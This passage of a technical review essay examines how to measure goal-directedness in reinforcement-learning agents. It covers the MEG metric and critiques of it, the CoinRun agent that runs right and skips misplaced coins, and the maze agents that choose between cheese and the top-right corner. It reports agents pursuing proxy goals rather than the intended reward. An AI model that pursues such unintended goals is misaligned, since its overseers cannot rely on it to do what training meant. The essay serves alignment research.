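MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure with no devices at all. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the degree to which a goal predicts a policy's actions better than random choice would. When an agent makes a series of decisions with full sight of the current situation, the definition amounts to

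MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k))].

U is the utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes, and π is the policy under study. The model policy π_β favors actions that lead to more utility, and favors them more strongly as β grows. It is otherwise as random as possible, hence the term "maximum entropy". The probability it gives action a in situation s is π_β(a | s), while random choice among k actions gives each 1/k. The sum runs over the decisions, E_π is the average over what π actually does, and max_β selects the β that best predicts π's actions.

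In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, and cheese is equally likely to be on either. A mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

A mouse that always moves right would score 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time. For the goal of being on the right-hand square, it would score 0.69, the same as a mouse that was trying to get there, because MEG compares a policy with random choice and always moving right is far from random. A detour test could tell the two mice apart.

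MEG also does not distinguish between policies that help the goal and policies that harm it. A policy that reliably takes the worst action scores as high as one that reliably takes the best, so an agent that presses against a wall while the target lies the other way could get a positive score. The paper mentions a simple correction, making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random.

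The researchers tested MEG on optimal policies in a 4-by-10 grid, where the goal region covered between one and four squares. As the region grew, the score for the true reward fell, since more policies would do well by accident. When the researchers used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal square and so looked strongly directed at that square alone. A policy can therefore score high for a narrower goal than the one it learned from.

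MacDermott and colleagues also warn that MEG describes behavior only in the situations the policy encounters. They suggest that true goals might still predict behavior when those situations change, while spurious goals would not, but they leave this to later work.

### The observer's choice of goals

Two papers from 2025 argue that no such score measures a property of the system alone. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so. A reward function that is zero everywhere is also consistent with any behavior. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, and they consider the choice of principle arbitrary.

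Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise another problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want it now or later. A goal can always be given another condition, and there is no general way to decide which version the mouse has. They conclude that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

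Another of their examples, a grid without cheese, is weaker. They argue that every policy in this grid is equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random looks like pursuing it. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, MEG is provably zero for anything the policy's actions cannot affect.

The corridor example supports the main objection, since raising the number of candidate goals from 20 to 200 changed the classification from agent to device. But the number of candidates matters much less for the policy that pressed against the closed end 20 times. Cutting it from 200 to 20 lowers the odds in favor of a device from 43 million to one to 4.3 million to one, so the policy still looks like a device.

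Adding a reward of one point for every "right" to the list has a much larger effect. This reward makes all 30 actions in the dead end optimal, so the path's probability under the agent mixture rises to about 1 in 6,200, and the score now favors calling the policy an agent by about 80 to 1. The label therefore does depend on the observer. But the reward that now explains the path is for an action, and no reward for reaching a target square explains it nearly as well. Under either label, the policy should press against the wall in the next dead end.

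The best reply is therefore to accept the objection for the word "agent" and compare specific goals by what they predict. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as one way to choose between descriptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that a measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to the candidate objectives. It adds that a good fit shows that behavior resembles the pursuit of some objective, not that the objective is the agent's own. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept such measures as useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions.

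The reply works only for goals that lead to different behavior in some layout the experimenter can build. Such a layout exists for "right" and "the top-right corner", but for "the corner" and "the place where two outer walls meet" it exists only if the experimenter can move the walls. Behavior in a few layouts also doesn't determine behavior in all the others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived theoretical limits on how well past behavior can predict an agent's behavior in new environments, even assuming that a world model guides the agent.

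### Work from 2026

Researchers have not settled on a standard measure. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists precise, measurable definitions of "goal" and "belief" among its problems for mathematicians. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. Their aim is legal accountability, and these scores would not distinguish an agent that seeks a corner from one that prefers moving in a particular direction. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies, so behavior in training covers only a small part of that map.

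Another difficulty is that a policy may have a target but lack the skill to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how fully a model uses its abilities, separately from how well it performs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for the cause of its mistakes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, move to a goal square through grids written as text.

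Mirroring or rotating the grids made no significant difference to the model's performance. This counts against a strong directional bias, unless the original grids already balanced the directions. However, when two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

The researchers also trained a small classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be coincidence, since there are only four possible moves, but the result suggests that many errors came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than from the lack of a target. If so, a score based only on the model's moves would understate how goal-directed it is.

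The reconstruction shows that the activity contains information about the grid, but not that the model uses this information to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in single layers, at positions like those the classifier had read, the moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once.

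## CoinRun: evidence that the agent moves right

The evidence about the CoinRun agent comes from simpler measurements than these scores. Researchers counted the coins it missed and watched what it did when a level continued past its usual end.

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places. They counted how often the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level.

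### Missed coins and accidental ones

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that cannot see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed coins less often than this baseline, even though it had never seen a misplaced coin in training.

At face value, seeing the coin made the agent slightly more likely to collect it. But the method of counting could also have produced the difference. The agent's miss rate excludes levels in which the character died or got stuck before the end. If the baseline counted every missed coin, including those in such levels, it would be higher even for an agent that behaved identically. A visible coin might also have confused the agent and made it get stuck more often, which would lower its miss rate even if it collected no more coins.

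Two later studies suggest any attraction to the coin is weak. Shah and colleagues tested their own CoinRun agent over 1,000 episodes with the coin visible and with it invisible, and the average rewards were nearly identical. With samples of that size, chance alone could shift the difference between success rates by about four percentage points, so they could have missed a small effect.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested their trained agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. They compared it with a policy that ignores the image and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right, which got the coin in 55.50%. In a sample this large, the gap of 3.63 points is too big to be chance, but attraction to the coin need not be the cause. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may simply have been better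 at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. An agent that survives longer passes more coins, so it has more chances to hit one by accident.

These figures are not directly comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline. One of the researchers on that earlier paper confirmed this to Armstrong and colleagues.

The success rate is a poor measure of what the agent pursues, because a policy that always heads right gets more than half the coins. The agent's behavior after missing a coin is more informative. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues illustrate, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin is in view behind the agent. Shah and colleagues published videos in which their agent dodges monsters, reaches the end without the coin and earns no reward before time runs out. An agent that was pursuing the coin and could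 see it would have had hundreds of steps to go back for it.

### A few misplaced coins in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with different percentages of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in only 2% of the levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, cut the misses to about a third, and higher percentages reduced them further.

Shah and colleagues instead trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent also collected coins in the other 80%, where it had never seen one during training.

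Both results show that this kind of network can learn to recognize a coin and go to it. The original agent's failure therefore came from its training, in which recognizing the coin made no difference to the reward. When some coins are moved from their usual position, an agent that runs past one gets no reward for that level, so training favors policies that respond to coins.

Adam Shimi noticed in the comments on jbkjr and Langosco's post that agents trained with more randomly placed coins died or got stuck more often. Shimi guessed that these agents had learned that running right was not enough, but had not become competent at anything more complicated. The researchers measured these failures in levels where the coin was usually at the end, so the unfamiliar coin positions of the main test can't explain them.

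### Through the end wall

None of this evidence shows whether the agent simply moves right or heads for the end of the level, because in ordinary levels the end wall stops it in either case. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable to test whether the agent would continue past the end.

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and each time it went through and continued to the right. If the trials were independent, this result gives 95% confidence that the agent would stop at the wall less than 3% of the time.

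Going through the wall is the less informative part of the result, even though the number is impressive. The network has no memory, so if a permeable wall looks like a solid one, the agent must respond to both in the same way until it is inside. Armstrong and colleagues observed an agent that kept jumping against a solid wall, and the same movements might have carried the character through a permeable one. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall might also press against it to stay in contact, and would then fall through a permeable wall by accident.

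The agent's behavior after the character passed through the wall is stronger evidence. The wall was now on the character's left, so the experiment had also become a displacement test. The agent would have had to move left to return to the wall, but it kept moving right, as a directional bias predicts.

One can object that the agent had never been beyond an end wall in training. If it had learned to approach a tall, left-facing wall, it might not have recognized the same wall from behind.

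This weakens the case against a wall target more than the case for a directional bias. With no familiar destination in the image, the agent could have stood still, jumped on the spot or wandered back and forth, but it went right, as we would expect from a directional bias. The result would be more convincing if the researchers had varied the scenery beyond the wall or shown the agent a second left-facing wall behind it.

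A target farther to the right is harder to rule out, because an agent trying to get as far right as possible would also go through the wall and keep going. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor as navigating "as far right as possible," which could refer to a habit or a destination. Making the level longer can't show which it is, because every extension leaves more space to the right.

### The critic and the wall

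The critic behaved differently from the actor. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor moved the character through to the other side, where the estimate was lower.

To see what affected the critic's estimates, Langosco and colleagues compared them for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

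They also calculated how strongly each pixel in the image affected the estimate. In the resulting maps, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the maps were hard to interpret. Saws, which kill the character, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, so the researchers ignored the sign of each effect and used only its strength. They concluded that the wall mattered more than the coin but could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

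The actor and the critic learned different things, even though both were trained on the same levels and share most of their network. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different built-in biases in the two. A more specific explanation may be that the actor and the critic have different tasks.

Because later reward counts for slightly less, the coin in a training level is worth about 74% of its full value when it is 300 steps away and 99% when it is 10 steps away. The risk of dying on the way lowers the first figure further. To predict reward accurately, the critic has to distinguish these two situations, and the end wall is a large, reliable sign that the coin is close. The actor doesn't have to distinguish them, because the best action in both is to move right unless there is an obstacle nearby.

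Training therefore pushes the critic to recognize the end of the level but puts little pressure on the actor to act differently there. The shared part of the network can supply information about the wall to both, but the actor need not use it.

The critic's peak is also a prediction that reward is near, not a target for the agent's behavior. The critic was never trained on anything beyond the wall, so its lower estimate there may be a response to unfamiliar scenery more than a sign that the character has gone too far.

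Langosco and colleagues also conclude from the disagreement that even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation, the policy might still be bad, because the actor might have learned a shortcut.

### Why ordinary levels contain no detour test

A detour test would be the best way to distinguish an agent that tends to move right from one that tries to get as far right as possible. In this test, the agent would have to move left before it could get any farther right. Ordinary CoinRun levels don't seem to require such a detour.

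In the paper that introduced the Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues describe CoinRun levels as platform sections with crates and obstacles, and they mention no layout that requires going back. They also offer harder variants of several games, including CoinRun, that require memory. For these variants, they remove "linearity constraints" from the level generator, which implies that ordinary levels run in a line from start to finish.

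The first CoinRun paper also supports this conclusion. Cobbe and colleagues built a separate game, CoinRun-Platforms, for agents that have to explore, with several coins scattered over larger levels. The agent sometimes has to retrace its steps in that game, so they gave it a network with memory.

The clearest evidence comes from a policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained with its observations masked, to find out what score is trivially achievable in each Procgen game. In CoinRun it scored 5 out of 10. Each level gives a reward of either 10 or nothing, so the policy reached the coin in about half the levels.

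If this policy used the paper's standard network, which has no memory, it received the same blank input at every step, so its action probabilities never changed and its behavior was a pure directional bias. Saws and chasms evidently hinder such a policy less than one might expect.

The score also limits how many levels can require a long retreat. In a corridor, a policy that moved right nine times in ten needed about 83,000 steps on average to back up five squares, and a CoinRun level lasts at most 1,000. A blind policy that finishes half the levels can't be meeting many obstacles that require such a retreat in the levels it finishes. In the other half, we can't tell from the score whether the policy failed because of a dead end or because it ran into a saw. An agent may also need to step left briefly to dodge a monster, but a rightward bias combined with local obstacle avoidance can account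 for that.

Success in ordinary levels therefore provides almost no evidence about whether an agent has a destination. Moving right and heading for the end require the same action nearly everywhere, so training could not have favored one over the other. The masked score also makes the directional explanation more plausible from the start, because early in training an agent can get half of the available reward by learning to prefer rightward actions, before it has learned to recognize anything on the screen.

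Researchers could put the trained agent in a level with a deep dead end. If it backed out and found the way round, that would be strong evidence against a simple directional bias. Getting stuck would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have no destination, or it might have one but lack the skill to backtrack, which training never required.

An experiment by Armstrong and colleagues shows that such networks can learn to turn back at the end wall. Their method, ACE, first collected images from the first 50 steps of 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward information. It then produced two guesses about what had been rewarded, roughly "reach the right" and "get the coin," and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After 100,000 more steps of training on the second guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It went back for the coin in situations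 where the original agent jumped against the wall. The two agents differ in design, since the new one received the two latest images instead of one, but the comparison suggests that nothing about the game or the wall makes going left especially difficult.

### What later studies found inside the agents

If the actor only needs to move right and avoid obstacles, its network does not need to use the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that the network does not use it. They wanted a CoinRun agent to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent asked a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, whenever its own action probabilities showed enough uncertainty.

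Over 1,000 test levels, the agent rarely asked for help when it encountered a misplaced coin. It asked most often at the far right wall, after missing the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize then that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected.

A simpler explanation is that training levels ended when the character took the coin, so the agent had little practice standing beside an end wall with no coin there, and training had not made any particular action more probable in that situation. This explanation doesn't require the agent to detect that anything is missing.

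The actor's uncertainty at the wall shows that it doesn't push right uniformly. A policy with fixed action probabilities would be equally certain everywhere, so seeing the wall must change the actor's probabilities. But this doesn't show that the agent is undecided between continuing right and turning back. All Procgen games share a set of 15 actions, and several of them, such as moving right and jumping right, have similar effects against a solid wall. An agent could be very uncertain about which of these to take and still be certain to press right.

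Trinh and colleagues then looked for information about the coin in the original agent's network. They trained two controllers, directly on levels with randomly placed coins, to choose at each step between the original agent's action and the helper's. One controller received the game image as input, while the other received only the activity in the original agent's second-to-last layer.

| What the controller saw | Help requested with the coin present | Help requested with the coin absent |
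|---|---|---|
| The game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The original agent's internal activity | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The first controller asked for help when a coin appeared, while the second tended to ask near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. Many coins in its training levels happened to be on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a controller that couldn't detect coins. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal activity does not represent the coin at all.

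That claim goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A controller may fail to use information that is present but hard to extract, and an earlier layer might contain information that is missing from the second-to-last one. Training a classifier to detect coins from the activity of each layer would test the claim more directly.

*Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, published a different CoinRun network and found an internal feature that appeared to detect coins in ordinary levels. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same method to levels with moved coins, they found several features that responded to coins together with saws or colored ground, but none that clearly detected coins regardless of their surroundings. They called the results somewhat inconclusive. The published network behaved just like their own agent, ignoring any coin it didn't bump into and running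 to the end of the level.

Hilton pointed out two complications in a comment on the post. The published network was trained on the original CoinRun, which showed the character's velocity as gray squares in the image. The test levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks these squares, so the coin's position was not the only change. The researchers also used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure how much those features contributed to the critic's estimate. A coin feature might have contributed something but been too weak for the method to select.

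These results are compatible with each other if the network detects a coin mainly as part of the familiar scene at the end of a level. They do not support the idea that the agent recognizes misplaced coins and prefers something else.

### "Right," "the end" and "the wall"

Hilton described the agent as "best described as trying to get to the end of the level" and "not the coin." This is good evidence that one of the creators of Procgen found the coin explanation untenable. Readers often also take it as support for a destination, but it doesn't show whether the agent seeks the end or merely keeps moving until it gets there. Hilton was contrasting the end of the level with the coin, and the forum post under discussion did not report the permeable-wall experiment.

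Of the three descriptions, "go to the wall" fits the actor's behavior worst. It fits the critic's estimates, but the actor went past the wall in every trial and did not turn back. The description could still be right if the agent did not recognize the wall from behind, an unfamiliar view, but that alone would not explain why it continued in the same direction after losing sight of its target.

"Reach the end of the level" is more flexible because "the end" can mean two things. If the wall marks the end, the description fails for the same reason. If the end is wherever the level stops, making the wall permeable moved the end farther right, and an agent seeking it should have gone through the wall. The second meaning fits the evidence, but only because it predicts the same movements as "move right" in every layout that anyone has tried.

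"Move right" also needs qualifying. The agent jumps chasms and dodges monsters, and its uncertainty rises at the end wall, so its actions depend on what it sees. A rightward bias with local obstacle avoidance explains all of this without assuming a destination. It also fits the game, since a blind policy can finish half the levels and training does not reward locating the end until the agent is almost there. It is the better description of the actor for now, though a successful retreat from a deep dead end would be enough to overturn it.

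## The maze agents: evidence that they head for the corner

CoinRun levels run in a line, so the agent never has to back out of a deep dead end. In large mazes it often does, which makes them a better place to look for a navigational target. The clearest evidence of one comes from the fixed-corner agent, which was trained with the cheese always in the top-right square. The 5×5 agent, which was trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5×5 region, is harder to describe.

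### Detours in ordinary mazes

Because the mazes have no loops, the mouse can't choose a route that avoids detours. To cross a maze n squares wide and n squares high from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, the mouse must gain n − 1 squares to the right and n − 1 squares upward. Each step left or down costs an extra step in the opposite direction. A route with k steps left or down therefore has a length of

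2(n − 1) + 2k.

In a 25-by-25 maze, a route without detours takes 48 steps. If the route takes 88 steps, 20 of them lead left or down.

The smallest mazes are an exception. A 3-by-3 maze is a U-shaped corridor, and whichever way the U opens, the route from bottom left to top right goes only up and right. A policy that favored those two directions would often succeed there. In large mazes, regularly reaching the corner requires choosing the correct branch at most forks, even when that branch first leads away from the corner.

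The fixed-corner agent had to learn this, since Koch and colleagues always put its only reward in the top-right square.

However, the test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so each required a new sequence of turns but posed the same kind of problem. Only the position of the cheese was outside the agent's training, and that makes no difference to an agent that ignores cheese. Such an agent, walking to the corner of a test maze, is doing the task it practiced for 200 million steps. The detours are therefore good evidence that it learned to find its way to a place, but they don't show whether it would still go there in surroundings unlike those of training.

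### How often the fixed-corner agent arrives

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the maze agents that Koch and colleagues had trained. Neither group reports how often the fixed-corner agent reaches the corner in unseen mazes, though Koch and colleagues published videos and described the behavior in words. Two sentences in their 2021 paper give the destination as the lower right corner, probably by mistake, since the training setup and a figure caption place it at the top right.

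The maze agents probably reach the corner in a high share of new mazes. They trained on 100,000 levels, and in CoinRun, agents trained on more levels did better on new ones. But without a figure, we can't tell how often the maze agents get stuck, or whether they get stuck mainly in mazes with long detours, as we would expect if they had a directional bias and avoided only local obstacles.

Its response to cheese is clearer. In *Maze-Solving Agents* (2023), Alex Turner, who supervised the study by Mini and colleagues, reports that this agent "never goes out of its way for the cheese" and that the cheese doesn't affect its decisions. This also counts against a directional bias, which should make the agent enter the cheese branch, at least for a few steps, whenever only that branch starts up or right.

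Walking past the cheese to the corner is weaker evidence that the agent prefers the corner to the cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the corner, so the agent could reach it without learning to respond to it. If it never did learn to, it wasn't choosing the corner over the cheese.

The top-right square's position on the screen varies with the size of the maze, because mazes smaller than 25 by 25 are surrounded by a border of solid wall. The agent therefore has to locate the corner from the layout. Neither group reports a test with moved landmarks, so the agent may be using the outer walls as a cue.

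### Cheese regions of growing size

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with cheese in progressively larger top-right regions. Mini and colleagues describe fifteen of these agents. The first was trained with cheese only in the top-right square, the second with cheese anywhere in the top-right 2×2 region, and so on up to 15×15.

According to Turner, the 2×2 agent rarely moves toward the cheese, while the agents trained on larger regions take detours to reach it. The 15×15 agent gets the cheese in nearly every test maze, although Turner found a few videos in which it didn't.

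This trend makes sense if agents learn to respond to cheese only when its position is informative. When the cheese can be in only one square, going to the corner is enough to find it. With a 5×5 region, an agent that goes to one square and stays there will miss most of the cheese. Maze size also matters, because the 5×5 region covers the whole maze when the maze is 5×5 squares or smaller. The 5×5 agent therefore had some practice at finding cheese anywhere in a maze. The 15×15 region covers the whole maze for more than half the range of maze sizes, so the 15×15 agent had this practice across more sizes.

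As the region grows, using the cheese helps agents more and learning a precise location for the corner helps them less, so the sweep doesn't show one corner target gradually weakening. Most later research concerns the 5×5 agent, which was trained with an intermediate region size.

### An arrow for every square

A video shows only one path through a maze. To see what the 5×5 agent would do from other positions, Mini and colleagues placed the mouse on every open square, ran the network, and drew an arrow there. The horizontal part of the arrow is the probability of moving right minus the probability of moving left, and the vertical part is the probability of moving up minus the probability of moving down. If the agent moves right with probability 0.7, left with 0.1, up with 0.03 and down with 0.07, the arrow extends 0.6 to the right and 0.04 down. The researchers call this plot a vector field.

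Each arrow works as a small displacement test because the network has no memory, so its action probabilities on a square don't depend on how the mouse got there. A reader can follow the arrows from any square to see where the agent would tend to go if it started there. However, a very short arrow may mean either that the agent stays where it is or that it is equally likely to move in opposite directions.

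If the agent has a bias toward up and right, the arrows in the plot should point up and right throughout the maze, even where a wall is in the way. If it is heading for the corner, they should follow the corridors, leading left and down out of dead ends where necessary. In a maze without loops, only one first step from each square leads toward the corner, so each square is a separate check on which reading is right.

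The published plots mostly look like those of an agent with one or more targets. In a typical plot, arrows near the cheese lead to it, and arrows elsewhere follow a path toward the top right. A fixed directional bias can't explain arrows that turn with the corridors. But the researchers picked these plots as examples, and they haven't published how many squares have arrows leading toward the corner.

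Mini and colleagues did average a related measure over 100 mazes with the cheese removed. For each square, they took the probabilities of the actions along the direct route from the start and calculated their geometric mean:

(π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t).

Here π₁ is the probability that the agent takes the correct first step, π₂ the probability that it takes the correct second step, and so on for t steps. The values were higher for squares near the route from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, so the agent tends to head for the top-right corner even with no cheese in view.

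This measure can't be converted into an arrival rate. A mean of 0.9 over 60 steps implies only about a 0.2% chance that the agent makes no wrong moves, but an agent can correct a wrong move and still arrive.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) describes a more demanding displacement test in a maze with no inner walls and no cheese. The 5×5 agent clearly preferred the upper-right corner only when it was near the edges and other corners. In the middle of the maze, its arrows had no distinct direction.

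Neither simple reading predicts this behavior. An agent biased toward moving up and right should have done so most freely in the open, and an agent with a robust corner target should have headed for the corner from anywhere. The agent may depend on nearby walls to work out where the corner is or how to reach it. But it had never been in an open field during training, so its behavior in the middle could also be a capability failure.

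When the experimenter put cheese in the top-right corner of the empty maze, the agent moved decisively toward it from a larger area, though still not from everywhere. Some of the agent's apparent attraction to the corner in training mazes may therefore have been attraction to the cheese there.

### Dead ends short of the corner

In some ordinary mazes, the 5×5 agent reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. In one of the researchers' frequent examples, the arrows converge on a dead end on the right-hand side, well below the top-right 5×5 region. Turner shows another maze in which the agent heads for a dead end. The researchers at first dismissed such mazes as exceptions to the idea that the agent has two goals, the cheese and the corner, but later concluded that its goals were more complicated.

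A simple bias explains this failure little better than a corner target does, even though an agent stuck at the right-hand side looks like one with a rightward bias. In the first of these mazes, the arrows in the rightmost column point down, away from the corner, where an agent biased toward up and right should go up. The agent also had to get through much of the maze to reach the dead end.

Training may partly explain this. The 5×5 agent always had cheese in the top-right region to guide it there, and the level ended when it reached the cheese. It never had to find the corner of a large maze with the cheese elsewhere. If it used the cheese to complete its route, moving the cheese would leave it with only approximate information about where to go.

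Peli Grietzer, who worked with Turner, also noticed that the agent is drawn toward the top right more strongly when the maze has a path to the absolute top-right corner of the image. Turner illustrates this by adding a corridor to that corner and leaving the rest of the maze unchanged.

The corridor gives the maze a new top-right square. An agent seeking the maze's own corner should go there, but no more readily than it went to the old corner. The stronger pull of the new square suggests that the 5×5 agent responds partly to how far up and to the right the reachable squares lie in the image. "A reachable place far to the upper right" would describe its target better than "the corner." The target is still a place, because the agent follows indirect corridors to reach it. Turner also strengthened the pull by changing the network's internal activity, which corrected the dead-end failures in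 several mazes.

### Cheese or corner

The 5×5 agent's choices between cheese and corner are the largest dataset on any of these agents. Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square, where the two routes split. They left out mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, where the agent had been trained to find it.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining mazes, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. Some of the other 1,500 or so runs ended outside the corner, so these data don't provide a corner-reaching rate for this agent either.

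The researchers then tested whether features of a maze could predict the outcome. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). They fitted the coefficients on 80% of the mazes and checked the predictions on the remaining 20%. Using three distances, the regression predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, making a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese."

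| Distance | Accuracy when used alone | Coefficient with all three | Accuracy if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increases. The distances must have been rescaled, because with a constant of 1.355, raw distances of ten or twenty squares would make success almost impossible. If they are measured in standard deviations from the average, the agent has a 79% chance of reaching the cheese in an average maze and a 49% chance when the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the exact sizes of the coefficients, but the cheese's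 distance from the corner clearly matters most.

Individual mazes show the same effect. In one, the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese on the right-hand side, but in another it doesn't go two squares out of its way for cheese near the start. In a third, the mouse is only three squares above the cheese but heads for the top-right corner.

In comments under the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), which preceded the paper of the same name, Monte M plotted how often the agent found the cheese against the cheese's position relative to the corner. The plots covered 10,000 mazes with decision squares. The agent always succeeded when the cheese was within the 5×5 region. Outside it, the success rate fell nonlinearly with distance. Monte M pointed out that the pattern doesn't establish a cause. Only large mazes can have cheese far from the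 corner, so some of the decline may reflect maze size.

A bias toward going up or right at forks could make the agent appear to pass a trade-off test, in which it gives up the cheese for the corner under some conditions and the corner for the cheese under others. None of the eleven features the researchers tried records which way either branch leads. Cheese close to the top-right corner is more likely to lie along a branch that goes up or right, so an agent with this bias would reach such cheese more often, and the regression would attribute this to the cheese's distance from the corner.

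Researchers could settle the question with the same data by grouping the mazes according to the first step of each branch. If the agent still skipped the cheese in many mazes where only the cheese branch starts up or right, a directional bias could not explain its choices. For now, the vector fields are better evidence against a bias than the regression is.

### Why straight-line distance matters

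The regression was also meant to test a simple account of the agent as having two goals of fixed value. Suppose the cheese is worth V_c and the corner V_k, and each step of delay multiplies value by γ. With the cheese d_c steps away and the corner d_k steps away, the agent should choose the cheese when

V_c × γ^(d_c) > V_k × γ^(d_k).

This condition depends only on the numbers of steps, because only steps take time. Suppose two mazes have the same path lengths, but a winding corridor in one makes the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese shorter. Under the two-goal account, the agent should make the same choice in both. If straight-line distance still affects its choice after the regression accounts for path length, the two-goal account is incomplete.

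Distance should also have little effect at the discount used in training, where 50 extra steps reduce a goal's value by only about 5%. A reduction that small would change the agent's choice only if it valued the cheese and the corner almost equally. But a trained agent might discount at a different rate from the training algorithm, so the straight-line effect is the more direct challenge.

The evidence for that effect is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Straight-line distance and path length from the decision square to the cheese usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.886, so few mazes help the regression separate their effects. Mini and colleagues measured how much correlations between the distances inflate the variance of each coefficient. With six distances in the model, the inflation factor was above 5 for both, and they treat anything above 4 as a warning. A factor of 5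 more than doubles the uncertainty in a coefficient.

Leaving out straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. According to a comment under the forum post, straight-line distance did not help at all in some of the regressions on a second batch of 10,000 runs, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The paper also prints a positive coefficient for it in a larger regression, but this is probably a misprint because, according to the text, the sign never changed.

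The results for other agents were similarly mixed. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for the thirteen agents trained on regions from 3×3 to 15×15, with about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for path length and for the cheese's distance from the corner were negative for all thirteen. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one. Their method pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, so a zero means that this distance added nothing useful to the prediction.

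Editing mazes by hand is a better test because the experimenter can change one distance and keep the others the same. When Mini and colleagues lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the agent became far less likely to pursue the cheese. The regression recorded whether the agent reached the cheese, and a longer path gives an agent that acts partly at random more chances to go astray. The edits answer this possible objection because they changed the agent's action probabilities at the decision square itself. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance were harder to make, and their results were mixed.

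Even if the straight-line effect is real, it could have more than one explanation. The agent might value the cheese more when the cheese looks close, as Mini and colleagues suggest. Or it might value the cheese at a fixed amount but estimate path lengths badly, relying partly on how close the cheese looks. The second explanation concerns the agent's skill at finding routes and is consistent with the two-goal account.

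An earlier regression with four distances may also support that account. It found that the agent was more likely to get the cheese when the decision square was farther from the top-right region, as the condition above predicts. A reader of the forum post thought this natural because a more distant corner should attract the agent less, making the cheese a better choice.

The researchers consider the result a statistical artifact, because this distance has the opposite effect when it is the only feature in the regression. But the change of sign doesn't prove that the effect is spurious. Decision squares far from the corner occur mainly in large mazes, where the cheese is often far from the corner too. Once the regression accounts for the cheese's position, the remaining effect may really be positive.

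### Several goals, one odd goal, or a weak network

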